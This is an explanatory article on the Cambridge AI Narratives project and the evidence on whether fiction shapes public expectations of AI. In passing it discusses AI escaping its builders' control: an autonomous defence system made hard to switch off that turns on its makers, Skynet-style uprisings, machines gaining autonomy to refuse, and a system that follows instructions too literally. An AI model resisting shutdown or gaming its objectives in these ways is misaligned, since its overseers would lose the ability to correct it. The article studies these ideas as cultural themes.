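# The Cambridge AI Narratives research on how fiction shapes expectations of AI

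## The project and its claim that stories about AI have real effects

The AI Narratives project studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines and how those stories affect the technology and public life. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at the University of Cambridge started it in 2017 with the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. The project's members pointed out that people had imagined intelligent machines for nearly three thousand years before anyone could build one, so people already had hopes and fears about AI when it arrived. They argued that these expectations influence which research gets funded, which products people accept and which rules governments write. *From Homer to HAL*, a University of Cambridge feature article about the project, called it the first large-scale work of its kind.

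Claire Craig, then the Royal Society's chief science policy officer, led the project with four Cambridge researchers. Stephen Cave, a philosopher who had spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office, directed CFI. Sarah Dillon joined on a one-year secondment from the Faculty of English. Kanta Dihal had just finished an Oxford doctorate on how writers explain quantum physics to adults and children. Beth Singler, a research fellow at Homerton College, had made a short documentary on whether robots should feel pain.

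A Leverhulme Trust grant to the centre funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Singler. The Royal Society's direct grant was only £2,013, according to REF 2021's *Impact case study database*, the public archive of Britain's national assessment of university research. Later work received larger grants. The AI company DeepMind gave £175,000 to a follow-on project, Global AI Narratives, and Templeton gave almost exactly as much. Boeing gave £92,295 for a study of how people see pilotless flight. DeepMind and Boeing both have a commercial interest in what the public thinks of AI, but neither funded the project's first major publication.

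The Royal Society published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* in December 2018. A short passage in it paired extreme hopes for AI with matching fears, an idea Cave and Dihal developed in a 2019 paper. The edited book *AI Narratives* (2020) traced the history of the English-language stories. The project's first phase had covered only the English-speaking West, and the team had named the rest of the world as the first gap to fill. Dihal led Global AI Narratives from 2018 to 2022, and *Imagining AI* followed in 2023.

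CFI is still active in 2026 as one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Cave is the centre's academic director and co-directs the institute. The centre's executive director is Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance (Institute for Technology and Humanity, *Dr Rachel Adams*). Dihal moved to Imperial College London in 2023 and remains an associate fellow of the centre. The Royal Society has archived its page on the project.

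### What counts as an AI narrative, and how the team worked

In its 2018 report, the team defined an AI narrative very broadly, as any portrayal of a machine to which someone has ascribed intelligence, including robots, androids, automata and hybrids such as cyborgs. The definition covers fiction, news coverage, advertising and scientists' own talks about their work. The team held that these combine into a "narrative ecosystem" that affects research, reception and regulation. This breadth suits a survey of culture, but it complicates any claim about causes. For example, evidence that an official's rash promise damaged an industry would count as evidence about an AI narrative, but it wouldn't show whether films have similar effects.

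The material came from four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018, with more than 150 participants. Speakers included AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Murray Shanahan, as well as literary scholars, historians, journalists, broadcasters and a civil servant. The first workshop dealt with the most common stories and their roots, the second with earlier technologies, and the third with the influence of stories on AI development. At the fourth, the organisers presented the results to science communicators and artists.

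Craig, Cave and their colleagues presented the report as a write-up of those discussions and stated that it was not a systematic review. A systematic review sets its search rules in advance and reports all the studies that meet them, including those that disagree. Nobody sampled novels or newspapers by a stated rule for this report, and a reader cannot tell how many of the 150 participants would have agreed with a given sentence. The report is therefore good evidence of what a wide circle of informed people thought in 2018, but much weaker evidence of how common a type of story is, and weaker still of what effects stories have. Four outside reviewers read the text, which helps catch errors but adds no data.

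Another reason for caution is that the findings closely match the concerns the team listed in the introduction as motivation for the project: a gap between the stories and the science, the prevalence of frightening stories, and a lack of diversity among the people who make them and appear in them. The workshops seem to have elaborated a view the organisers already held, and their design could not easily have overturned it.

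### Bodies, extremes and a narrow cast

The first finding is embodiment, the habit of picturing AI with a physical body, usually a human-shaped one. The team gave three reasons. People in the West take humans to be the most intelligent animals, so they model other intelligent beings on themselves, as they did with gods and angels. They also imagine machines doing human jobs, as when Hephaestus's golden attendants replace servants in the *Iliad* and C-3PO replaces a translator in *Star Wars*. Finally, film and television need bodies on the screen, and human actors are the easiest way to supply them. A body usually brings a gender with it, often an exaggerated one, like the muscular Terminator or the beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina*. The team named several exceptions, including E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, where humanity depends on a system spread through its whole world, and the ship-sized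 and city-sized intelligences of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

Portrayals of AI also tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes. The team suggested that the hopeful ones arise because people see AI as a kind of master technology, which promises to amplify the intelligence behind every other human achievement. It attributed the fearful ones mostly to the craft and business of storytelling. Stories need conflict, and a perfect world makes a dull story. Studios approve new films based on the success of old ones, so the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, was about to reach its sixth instalment when the report appeared. Newspapers short of time and advertising income reuse the same familiar pictures.

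The one quantitative analysis supporting this part is by Gabriel Recchia, a Cambridge researcher. He analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or its loss, recurs in films about AI. Participants in an earlier Royal Society public dialogue on machine learning had also raised the issue of control. This match suggests that films may influence people's concerns, but people might worry about controlling a powerful technology even if they had never seen a film about it.

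The third finding is that there is little diversity among authors, characters and the machines themselves. Stock pictures of robots tend to show a white plastic man with European features. In *Ex Machina*, a man judges whether a female robot has a human-like mind, and her maker has chosen him because he will find her attractive. The team traced the pattern to unequal access to training, money and influential platforms, and to the same commercial caution that leads studios to keep making sequels. They thought services such as Netflix might increase diversity, because a small production can now reach a large audience, and a single unconventional success gives studios a new model to copy.

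### From public ignorance to bad regulation

The argument that stories about AI have real effects starts from how little most people know about the technology, which is well documented. A 2017 survey for the Royal Society found that 9% of respondents had heard the term "machine learning" and 3% said they knew at least a fair amount about it, though 89% knew of at least one application. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited these figures in *AI in the UK* (2018).

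The team went on to argue that people who do not know the technology form their expectations from the applications they have used and from common stories about the future. Its only reference for this claim was the same Lords report. The committee had no measurements of the influence of stories either. It relayed the opinion of witnesses, many of them AI researchers, who complained that Hollywood and sensational journalism had given the public an unduly negative view. One witness it cited, Will Slocombe of the University of Liverpool, had also spoken at the project's first workshop, so the two reports are not wholly independent.

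The Royal Society's public dialogue is even some evidence against the claim that stories about AI have real effects. Participants judged machine learning case by case, asking who was using it, with what intention, who would benefit and whether a human took part in the decision. These questions do not suggest that killer robots dominated their thinking. However, scientists were in the room, and the participants may have reasoned differently before they arrived.

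The 2018 report also claims that the stories mislead, because fiction and much non-fiction focus on a small part of AI research or on machines "decades if not centuries away". This was expert judgement, made four years before the release of ChatGPT, and the suggestion of centuries now looks doubtful. Under future research, the team listed case studies comparing media stories with the underlying science, which they expected would "evidence the disconnect", so they evidently did not think they had that evidence yet.

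The researchers argue that inflated hopes and false fears cause different harms. Inflated hopes feed a bubble, developers over-promise to keep up with it, and when it bursts the public loses confidence in the technology and its advocates. False fears draw attention to humanoid robots and away from existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. They may also put people off useful products.

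Both high hopes and false fears about AI can affect governments and funders. Politicians respond to the stories because voters do, or they absorb the stories themselves. High hopes may persuade them to leave an industry alone when it needs rules or support, while false fears may lead them to restrict it too heavily or spend time regulating something that will never need it. Research money may also flow to whatever is prominent in the stories. The team states outright that narratives have real-world effects, but describes the particular effects almost entirely with "can", "could" and "may". The closest example of fiction reaching officials is Dihal's remark, in the University of Cambridge feature, that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to the laws of robotics Isaac Asimov invented for his stories. The reference shows that somebody in the Navy knew Asimov's work, but not that it changed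 a decision.

The history of AI funding gives some support to the claim about a bubble. The Lords committee reported in *AI in the UK* that DARPA, the American defence research agency, cut its AI funding by a third between 1987 and 1989, as enthusiasm faded for expert systems. These programs, which encode a specialist's rules, had proved expensive and hard to keep up to date. The disappointment was with a product, and fiction played no visible part in it. The committee thought it unclear whether British funding had fallen at all after the critical Lighthill Report of 1973.

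### Nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

Most of the evidence on effects comes from three older debates. The second workshop brought together scientists and others who had been prominent in those debates. The team wrote up their accounts as case studies, noting that they reflected individual experience.

Nuclear power is the most detailed example. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". The technology did progress, but more slowly than promised, which affected investment and policy, and critics were still quoting Strauss decades later. Fear, raised first by the mushroom clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki and later by the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, influenced regulation. Some participants said this fear had partly helped, because it led people in the field to build safety into their working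 culture. The team agreed, although the point fits awkwardly with the warnings about false fears, and concluded that narratives of extreme fear can be beneficial when they bring safety into research and regulation early.

Supporters of genetically modified (GM) crops talked about feeding the world and enriching rice with vitamin A, while opponents asked who owned the seeds and who would profit. The team called the crops a lightning rod for wider worries about globalisation, corporate power and the legacy of colonialism, and arguments about these could crowd out discussion of the actual risks and benefits. The team saw a similarity to AI, which a few large companies also dominate. Witnesses to the Lords committee made the same comparison, and the committee attributed the GM backlash to companies' failure to show ordinary consumers what they would gain.

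The lesson from climate change is mainly about language. Terms such as "low confidence" and "uncertainty" mean different things to scientists and to other people, and careful statements of doubt can damage trust. Whether people see the problem as technological or environmental also affects the remedies they favour, from geoengineering to changes in behaviour. Harms that are decades away can leave people feeling powerless or uninterested.

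These cases make it plausible that public descriptions of a technology affect how well it does. They give little support to the narrower claim about fiction, because the team chose to focus them on non-fictional narratives. In the nuclear case, the frightening images were photographs of real events, so it is hard to separate the effect of the story from the effect of the bomb.

### Advice to communicators, and who listened

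Based on these cases, the team advises communicators to say how confident they are about each claim and to build the uncertainty into the story they tell. Communicators should also look for images other than the humanoid robot, such as ant and bee colonies, companies as a form of collective intelligence, or the mundane jobs that AI already does. Research funders should pay for public engagement, and organisers should bring in people who have been left out of the debate. Scientists can also use familiar films, for example by starting from the Terminator and explaining what is implausible about it.

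The team wrote that attempting to control public narratives "is neither achievable nor desirable". The Lords committee similarly concluded that government should neither intervene in how the media report AI nor promote an entirely positive picture of it. The Royal Society was less restrained when publicising the report in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which opened with a call to diversify portrayals in order "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Securing confidence is a different aim from keeping the public well informed, and some of the Lords' witnesses had warned against building trust for its own sake, since certain uses of AI would not deserve it.

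The project found an audience. Its members appeared on BBC radio and contributed to an exhibition at the Barbican in London that drew 88,811 visitors. DeepMind shaped a 2018 roundtable on public debate about AI around an essay by Cave and Dihal, and Dillon ran a storytelling session at a UNESCO forum in Paris that more than 400 people attended overall. Most of this record comes from the case study that Cambridge submitted to REF 2021, where universities compete for credit, so it was compiled to show the project's successes.

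The team gave evidence to the Lords committee in 2017. The committee's chairman called it "revelatory" and wrote that members had not previously considered the effect of fiction on public perception in this way. The committee's chapter on public engagement opens with the gap between AI in popular culture and AI in reality, although its passage on Hollywood cites other witnesses. Tabitha Goldstaub, who had spoken at the fourth workshop, chaired the AI Council, a body of outside experts that advised the British government. She credited the project with directly influencing the creation of the council's working group on narratives and called the research a contributing factor in government policy on AI, but the case study names no law, budget or regulation that changed because of it.

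## Four hopes, four fears and where they come from

Cave and Dihal set out their full scheme in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019). They surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works from the Anglophone West and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes the material as news articles, literary works and films.

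The four hopes build on one another. People want to stay alive and healthy (immortality), to be free of drudgery (ease), to spend their free time on whatever pleases them (gratification) and to have the power to protect this comfortable life (dominance). Each hope is paired with a fear. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018), published in the journal *Nature*, retells stories that illustrate three of the pairs.

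The hope for immortality comes with the fear of inhumanity, that people who extend their lives with technology may lose their identity and become more machine than human. According to a legend, which is probably false, the philosopher René Descartes had a clockwork copy made of his daughter Francine, who had died of scarlet fever at five, and took it on a voyage to Sweden in a casket. When sailors forced the casket open, the mechanical child sat up, and the horrified crew threw it overboard. The hope for ease comes with the fear of obsolescence, that machines which take over our work will leave no need for us. In Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people have handed every task to a single system and can no longer live without it.

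The hope for gratification is paired with the fear of alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to each other. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), Nathanael falls in love with Olimpia, and the discovery that she is an automaton drives him to suicide. The hope for dominance is paired with the fear of an uprising, in which a people's own AI turns on them. In the *Terminator* films, the defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity.

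Other researchers have divided similar material differently. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, searched the Internet Movie Database for films about robots and AI, found 113, and ran 565 pages of synopses through software that groups texts by vocabulary. The software produced six clusters, from which they derived four types of AI. These are an individual machine that helps humanity, an individual machine that opposes it, a system that helps and a system that opposes. This classification keeps the split between hope and fear but replaces the four desires with a distinction between individual machines and whole systems, which Cave and Dihal's pairs don't make. The four pairs are a useful way to order the stories, but a different method may not produce them.

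### How a hope turns into its fear

Cave and Dihal's central claim in their 2019 paper is that the hopes are unstable. The conditions needed to fulfil each hope also make the matching fear possible, and which of the two comes about depends on control.

Dominance shows the steps most clearly. Suppose a country wants to be safe from its enemies, or to rule them, and builds an intelligent defence system. A system that waited for a human order at every step would add little, so the builders let it identify threats, choose a response and act faster than any officer could. They also make it hard to disable, because an enemy would try. The country has what it hoped for as long as the system acts for its builders. But if they lose control of it, its speed, weapons and resistance to being switched off would work equally well against them, and would make control hard to regain.

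This reasoning shows that an uprising would be possible, but not that it would be likely. Any army strong enough to defend a state is also strong enough to overthrow its government, but most armies never do. A story in which machines turn on their makers therefore needs a motive or a malfunction. Cave and Dihal find the motive in a conflict between what people want machines to do and how they want to treat them. People want beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", with minds of their own but the position of a servant. Dihal said similarly in a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education that the qualities that would let machines fulfil our hopes would also give them the autonomy to refuse.

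The explanation based on control fits uprising much better than the other fears. In the stories of inhumanity and alienation, no machine rebels. The treatment works, or the artificial companion is perfect, and the harm is in what people become by using it. In the case of obsolescence, a worker can lose a job to a machine that does exactly what its owner wants, and how bad that is depends largely on who owns the machine and who shares in the profits. "Control" therefore means control over a machine in one pair, over a livelihood in another and over oneself in the remaining two. Using one word for all three makes the scheme look more unified than it is.

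The history in the *Nature* essay also complicates the idea that the fear is built into the hope. According to Cave and Dihal, humanoid machines in ancient Greek stories mostly stood for simple hopes, such as a servant who always obeys or a soldier who never tires. Western Europe then lost the skill of making automata for centuries, while the Byzantine Empire and the Arab world preserved it, and Westerners came to regard such machines with awe and suspicion. In later legends, medieval scholars build talking bronze heads that are eventually destroyed. The story of rebellion, which Cave and Dihal consider the most potent of the fears, took hold with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". By then Europe had been through industrialisation, revolution and mechanised war. This history suggests that people's circumstances had much to do with when they became afraid,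 though it does not refute the argument, because an instability can exist long before anyone notices it.

### A survey of the British public

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of the UK public about these hopes and fears. The sample came from an online panel that the market research company GfK managed for the BBC, where Kate Coughlan worked. The researchers weighted the answers of 1,078 people to match the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI went beyond the opening questions. They could describe AI in their own words before reading a short definition. They then saw eight statements, one for each hope and fear, in random order and with no sign that they formed pairs.

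Respondents marked the statements they had heard in the media or in conversation. They then rated each one from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true on another ten-point scale. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, while "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

| Statement | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
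| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. More people answered "likely" than "unlikely" for ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising, though fewer than half answered "likely" in each case. The paper's average scores are hard to trust. Gratification averages 6, above the middle of the scale, even though nearly three times as many people were concerned about it as excited. That is possible only if most people chose a number near the top of their band.

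Cave and colleagues saw two signs of the pairing in these results, one of which is that people had heard of each hope about as often as the fear paired with it. The gap is two points for ease and obsolescence but 14 for dominance and uprising. The overall match would be closer if immortality were paired with alienation and gratification with inhumanity. The wording may account for much of the similarity. The researchers note that four statements described extremes, such as living forever, and that people had heard of these less often than the statements about gradual change. These four were the least familiar of all, and they make up two complete pairs.

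The other sign is that gratification and dominance, which the researchers had meant as hopes, caused more concern than excitement. They took this to suggest that many people see the same scenario behind a hope and its paired fear, and react to it however it is framed. This is plausible for gratification. The statement offered a perfect friend, always ready to listen, and some respondents wrote that they worried about machines replacing people. But people may also dislike the idea of an artificial friend without expecting it to distance them from other people. Dominance was a poor test because the statement promised "smarter weapons", and the researchers concede that new weapons may cause anxiety whichever country owns them.

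The framing made a large difference. In every pair, the fear worried more people than the hope did. Obsolescence, for example, worried 51% of respondents, while ease worried 13%. Those figures should have been much closer if respondents had been reacting to a shared scenario rather than to the wording.

The survey's statements also had faults. The uprising statement said that AI might enable computers to become "more powerful than us" but didn't mention rebellion, so the 30% who thought it likely were not necessarily predicting a revolt. The obsolescence statement mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, which the researchers admit conflated it with alienation. The scale also forced anyone who felt both strong excitement and strong concern to pick a number in the middle, as an indifferent person would. A better test would check whether the same individuals who expect ease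 also expect obsolescence, but the paper gives only totals. The survey is good evidence that these ideas were circulating in Britain and that several of them worried people, but it is weak evidence for the pairing.

A quarter of the people who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, which fits the earlier finding on embodiment, and 7.7% expressed anxiety, although the question asked only what AI was. Men were more likely than women to have heard of uprising (48% to 39%), and the researchers suggested that this might be because science fiction was long aimed at adolescent boys. Respondents with more education and income were also more familiar with it, which surprised the researchers because tabloids so often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator.

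About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. They wrote that companies would go ahead regardless, that politicians never listened or that nobody could stop the technology. They lacked control over the people who build AI, a problem that the four pairs of hopes and fears hardly address.

Later researchers have mostly borrowed the scheme's categories. Abbonato (2024), in *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution*, used the four pairs as background for a study of tweets from six European countries, but called ease "freedom" and, in one table, called dominance "security". Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, applied the pairs to popular films such as *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*. Neither study tested whether the hopes and fears come in pairs.

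For their study of 330 Americans, Moreira and colleagues borrowed only one question from the British survey, which asked how people would describe AI to a friend. Their design avoids two of the earlier problems. Participants rated hope and fear on separate scales, and they wrote down their own hopes and fears before seeing anyone else's, without being given the eight categories. The researchers concluded that the public fears AI getting out of control. This supports the emphasis on control, but not the division into four hopes and four fears.

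### Slaves, uploaded minds and the word "control"

*AI Narratives*, edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon, has 16 chapters, seven on historical periods from Homer to modernism and nine on themes. In a review, Henrickson (2020) found the idea of the machine as a slave throughout the book. Genevieve Liveley and Sam Thomas, for example, read Homer's intelligent machines as artificial slaves, who rank above a tool such as an oar but below a human being. E. R. Truitt finds that medieval writers imagined artificial servants that spy and guard boundaries for those in power. Kevin LaGrandeur argues that people in the Renaissance wanted servants so powerful that they would threaten their masters' rule.

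Dihal develops the idea furthest in her chapter, *Enslaved Minds*. She argues that throughout history, people who achieved a life of ease did so by passing their work to an exploited underclass. Giving a machine a mind raises a moral difficulty that giving it muscle power does not, and a machine with a mind might be as justified in rebelling as human slaves were. She reads *R.U.R.*, the film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's Thessaly novels (2014–2016) against the history of slave revolts. She concludes that the uprising story "is not about the technology itself" but reflects much older accounts of people used as tools.

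On this reading, the machines rebel because their makers have wronged them, a motive that the argument from instability lacked. The reading works well for *R.U.R.*, where the robots are workers, but less well for Skynet, which is a weapon rather than an oppressed labourer. The four hopes and four fears are real themes in these stories, but they do not match up one to one. In Dihal's account the uprising grows out of the hope for ease, whereas the 2019 scheme attaches it to dominance. Similarly, ScienceGate's *AI Narratives* listing summarises Kate Devlin and Olivia Belton's chapter on female robots as linking fantasies of sex and companionship, which belong under gratification, with a fear of technology escaping our control.

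Cave's (2020) chapter *AI: Artificial Immortality and Narratives of Mind Uploading* addresses the hope of immortality by examining the proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer, especially in the non-fiction of the technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. He argues that storytelling techniques in such books helped the idea win public support. Novels and films have been more critical, and Cave uses them to explore three problems with uploading, which he calls identity, stability and substrate. The problem of identity, whether the copy would still be the same person, is another form of the fear of inhumanity. The 2018 report had mostly treated fiction as a source of distortion, but in this case the fiction was more careful than the technologists.

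The book ends with Recchia's study of film subtitles from the silent era to the present. He combined computer analysis of the text with close reading. Henrickson reports that many of the uses of "control" Recchia found express a fear that humans or machines will lose it. Because he reached the theme by a different method, his study supports Cave and Dihal's emphasis on control better than the British survey does. However, a film can show people losing control of a machine without anyone saying the word, and a study of subtitles would miss this. Recchia also regrets that films more often show haywire circuits and robot rebellion than the ways real systems fail, such as a machine that follows its instructions too literally and hurls a pancake to keep it in the air for as long as possible.

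Henrickson praised the book as a foundation for later work but thought it gave too little attention to non-fiction. Cave's chapter supports this criticism by showing how much influence non-fiction can have. Henrickson also complained that the contributors kept discussing familiar examples such as *Blade Runner* without referring to one another.

Her more serious objection is that the book never deals adequately with the intellectual autonomy of machines. She wrote that the contributors always measure machines against humans and largely restate the accepted view of machines as superhuman, as slaves or as both. This objection applies directly to the four pairs, because the argument about uprising depends on machines that can choose to disobey. Comparing machines with human slaves can explain why a machine with a slave's grievances would rebel, but it gives little idea of what a machine without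 grievances would do.

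## Whether fiction changes what people expect

The four pairs describe what the stories contain, and the British survey found many of the same hopes and fears among the public. That overlap does not show that the stories caused the fears, because at least three other explanations predict it too. If fiction did change expectations, some people would expect something different from AI today had they watched or read different stories.

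Stories and opinions may both reflect older social anxieties. Pintér's (2026) Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, likens the runaway AI of *The Matrix* to Pandora's box and the plot of *Ex Machina* to Pygmalion's love for his statue. Pintér concludes that science fiction alone can't be blamed for fears so much older than the genre. Dihal's reading of the uprising as a story about slavery also supports this view. Fiction could still spread an old fear to new people, but the fear might well have reached them without it.

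The technology itself may also shape both stories and opinions. A screenwriter and a warehouse worker can each read about automation and start to worry about jobs, without either influencing the other. Or people's opinions may shape what they watch, if those who already distrust machines choose films that match their views.

A randomised experiment would rule out all three explanations for any effect it found, because chance decides who sees the film. Interviewing the same people over several years would show whether the viewing or the worry came first. If opinion jumps when a product arrives but hardly moves when a film does, the technology is the better explanation. Comparing countries helps only if they have different stories and are otherwise alike, which is rare.

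### What people say about their sources

In the British survey, 14 of the 622 people who described AI (about 2%) mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title repeats the words of the question. *The Terminator* and *Star Trek* got two mentions each, and *I, Robot* and *Star Wars* got one each.

This is weak evidence in either direction, because nobody asked the respondents where their ideas came from. Someone whose whole picture of AI came from films could have written "thinking robots" and not been counted, and someone who mentioned the Terminator may only have wanted a quick illustration. Cave and colleagues said the sample was too small for valid conclusions. Dihal made a stronger claim in Research Comms Podcast's *Interview with AI expert, Dr Kanta Dihal*, saying that the survey had revealed *The Terminator*, *A.I.* and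 *I, Robot* as the films "that influenced most people", a finding that does not appear in the published paper.

Other questions produce much higher figures. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and asked where they had learned about AI. Films or TV shows came third at 40%, behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%), and only 13% named their own experience of products that use AI. In a study by Nader and colleagues that Pintér describes, 11% of Americans asked to sum up AI in one word chose something from fiction, such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Fiction is clearly one way people encounter the idea of AI, but they can learn about AI from a film without believing what it shows.

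Pintér reports that Hughes and Kitzinger ran 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews for a 2008 study of GM crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often brought up science fiction, but frequently as a joke, a criticism or a shorthand for a view they already held. Kitzinger later called science fiction an "alibi" that lets scientists dismiss public concerns about risk without debating them. The study predates today's AI, but it suggests that mentioning the Terminator isn't always a sign that fiction has influenced someone's views.

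The 2018 report also claimed that stories affect the people who build AI. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK for a pilot study of this, *What AI researchers read*. They found that literature played a role in six areas: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of possible futures. One researcher had wanted to work in cognitive robotics because of Asimov's robot stories. Another said that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team think about a cooler interface, though it had not given them their ideas. A major AI research centre had named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, which one interviewee took as a hint to read their work.

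Dillon (2022) writes in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that claims of fiction directly influencing inventions are very rare and often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people credit his fiction with it. His fictional space elevator did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying to design one, without success.

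The interviews make it plausible that fiction influences researchers' careers and conversations, but they rely on memory and have no comparison group. A child who loves machines is likely to read Asimov and also to study robotics, so the reading may not have led to the career. Most of the examples also concern inspiration or reflection, so they provide little evidence about whether frightening stories make researchers more afraid.

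### *Imagining AI* and the stories of other regions

If fiction shapes expectations, people who grew up with different stories should expect different things from AI. The Global AI Narratives project did not set out to test this, but it gathered relevant material. *Global AI Narratives*, a grant description from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, assumes that public perceptions will "largely determine" how AI is developed, used and regulated. The project planned to hold ten regional workshops for scholars, communicators and artists, and to collect stories from parts of the world that the Western debate had neglected.

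The resulting book, *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Cave and Dihal, has 25 chapters. Two introduce the subject, and the others cover Europe; the Americas and the Pacific; Africa, the Middle East and South Asia; and East and Southeast Asia. Their subjects include the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the fiction of the Indian film-maker Satyajit Ray and South Korean policy documents. In *Toward a pluralism of perspectives on AI*, Ho and Hoang (2024) single out a Chinese story, "The Rooster Prince", whose three laws of robotics require robots to observe propriety. The book shows that this variety exists, but it does not measure how many people in a country know a given story or what they believe after hearing it.

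Three chapters show how many things other than fiction can make one country's view of AI differ from another's. Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White write about Japanese engineers who try to give robots heart, or *kokoro*. An article about their fieldwork in Anthropology News describes companion robots such as Palro, a communication partner for elderly people, and Sony's robot pet aibo, whose name plays on the Japanese word for "partner". In a related essay, *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, White and Katsuno (2022) argue that engineers build cultural assumptions about emotion into code and hardware. Culture could therefore affect opinion through the products people encounter, even without films. Katsuno and White also treat the emphasis on heart as a way for engineers to distinguish Japanese robotics from its Western rivals, so the friendly Japanese robot is partly an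 image that the industry promotes.

Bing Song's chapter is about the influence of Chinese philosophy on ideas of AI. She made a similar case in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*. She argues that aspects of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. But as an article on Big Think points out, early thinkers in these schools often criticized machines. When a tradition has texts on both sides, people can use it to explain almost any attitude after the fact. The views of some philosophers are also a poor guide to what China's 1.4 billion people think.

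Abeba Birhane's chapter is hardly about stories. In a 2020 article with the same title, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane argues that Western technology monopolies share the colonial powers' desire to dominate, but are driven by corporate agendas rather than governments. Their products carry Western values and enter the Global South with little regulation or scrutiny. Friendlier robots in films would not address this distrust of AI, because it is a response to who owns the technology.

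### Doraemon and the Terminator

The best-known comparison is between Japan and the English-speaking world. Dihal told the Research Comms Podcast that the greatest difference she had found was in Japan, where the mascot of AI is Doraemon, a cuddly blue robot cat from the future. She called an earlier robot hero, Astro Boy, the opposite of the Terminator. Hironori Kasahara, a computer scientist at Waseda University, made the same point in a speech at the project's Tokyo workshop. Astro Boy's inventor builds him to replace a son who died in a car accident, much as Descartes supposedly built a replacement for his daughter Francine. Descartes's robot horrifies a ship's crew, while Astro Boy becomes a friend and helper.

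When the interviewer asked whether such stories affect how societies respond to AI, Dihal answered "absolutely". But her account also suggests other causes. She noted that Japan wants care robots because its population is ageing, while in India unemployment is the more pressing issue. In The Good Robot's *Decolonising AI Narratives with Kanta Dihal*, she credited ancient Japanese and Chinese philosophies in which humans are one of many kinds of intelligent being. An article for the Barbican reports the view that animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, makes people more open to the idea of objects coming to life. If that is right, animism could have produced both Doraemon and the relaxed attitude to robots, and the cartoon would reflect that attitude rather than cause it.

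Opinion surveys partly support the contrast. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in the 2026 Ipsos AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries, 62% of Britons said that products using AI made them nervous and 29% said they were excited. PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026) gives the Japanese figures as 31% nervous and 47% excited. Britons were thus twice as likely to be nervous, as one would expect if stories like Doraemon shaped attitudes to AI.

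But the Japanese are not consistently optimistic. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* used the 2024 wave of the same survey and found that Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society. In this they were closer to respondents in several Western countries than to those in the rest of Asia. The paper suggested three causes, none of which was fiction: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in government and business, and little use of AI. About 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, against 30% to 55% in comparable countries.

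The way people answer surveys may explain part of the puzzle. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows that Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement across eight statements about AI, including statements of excitement and nervousness. A general reluctance to agree would make the Japanese look less frightened and less hopeful than they are. But it can't explain why they reported more excitement than Britons in 2026, so some real difference probably remains.

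Evidence from more countries weakens the case that fiction changes what people expect of AI. Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" and sorted the answers into groups. The table gives the share of answers in two of those groups and, among people aware of AI, the share who expected it to be mostly good for society.

| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Mostly good for society |
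|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 18% |
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 21% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 18% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 23% |
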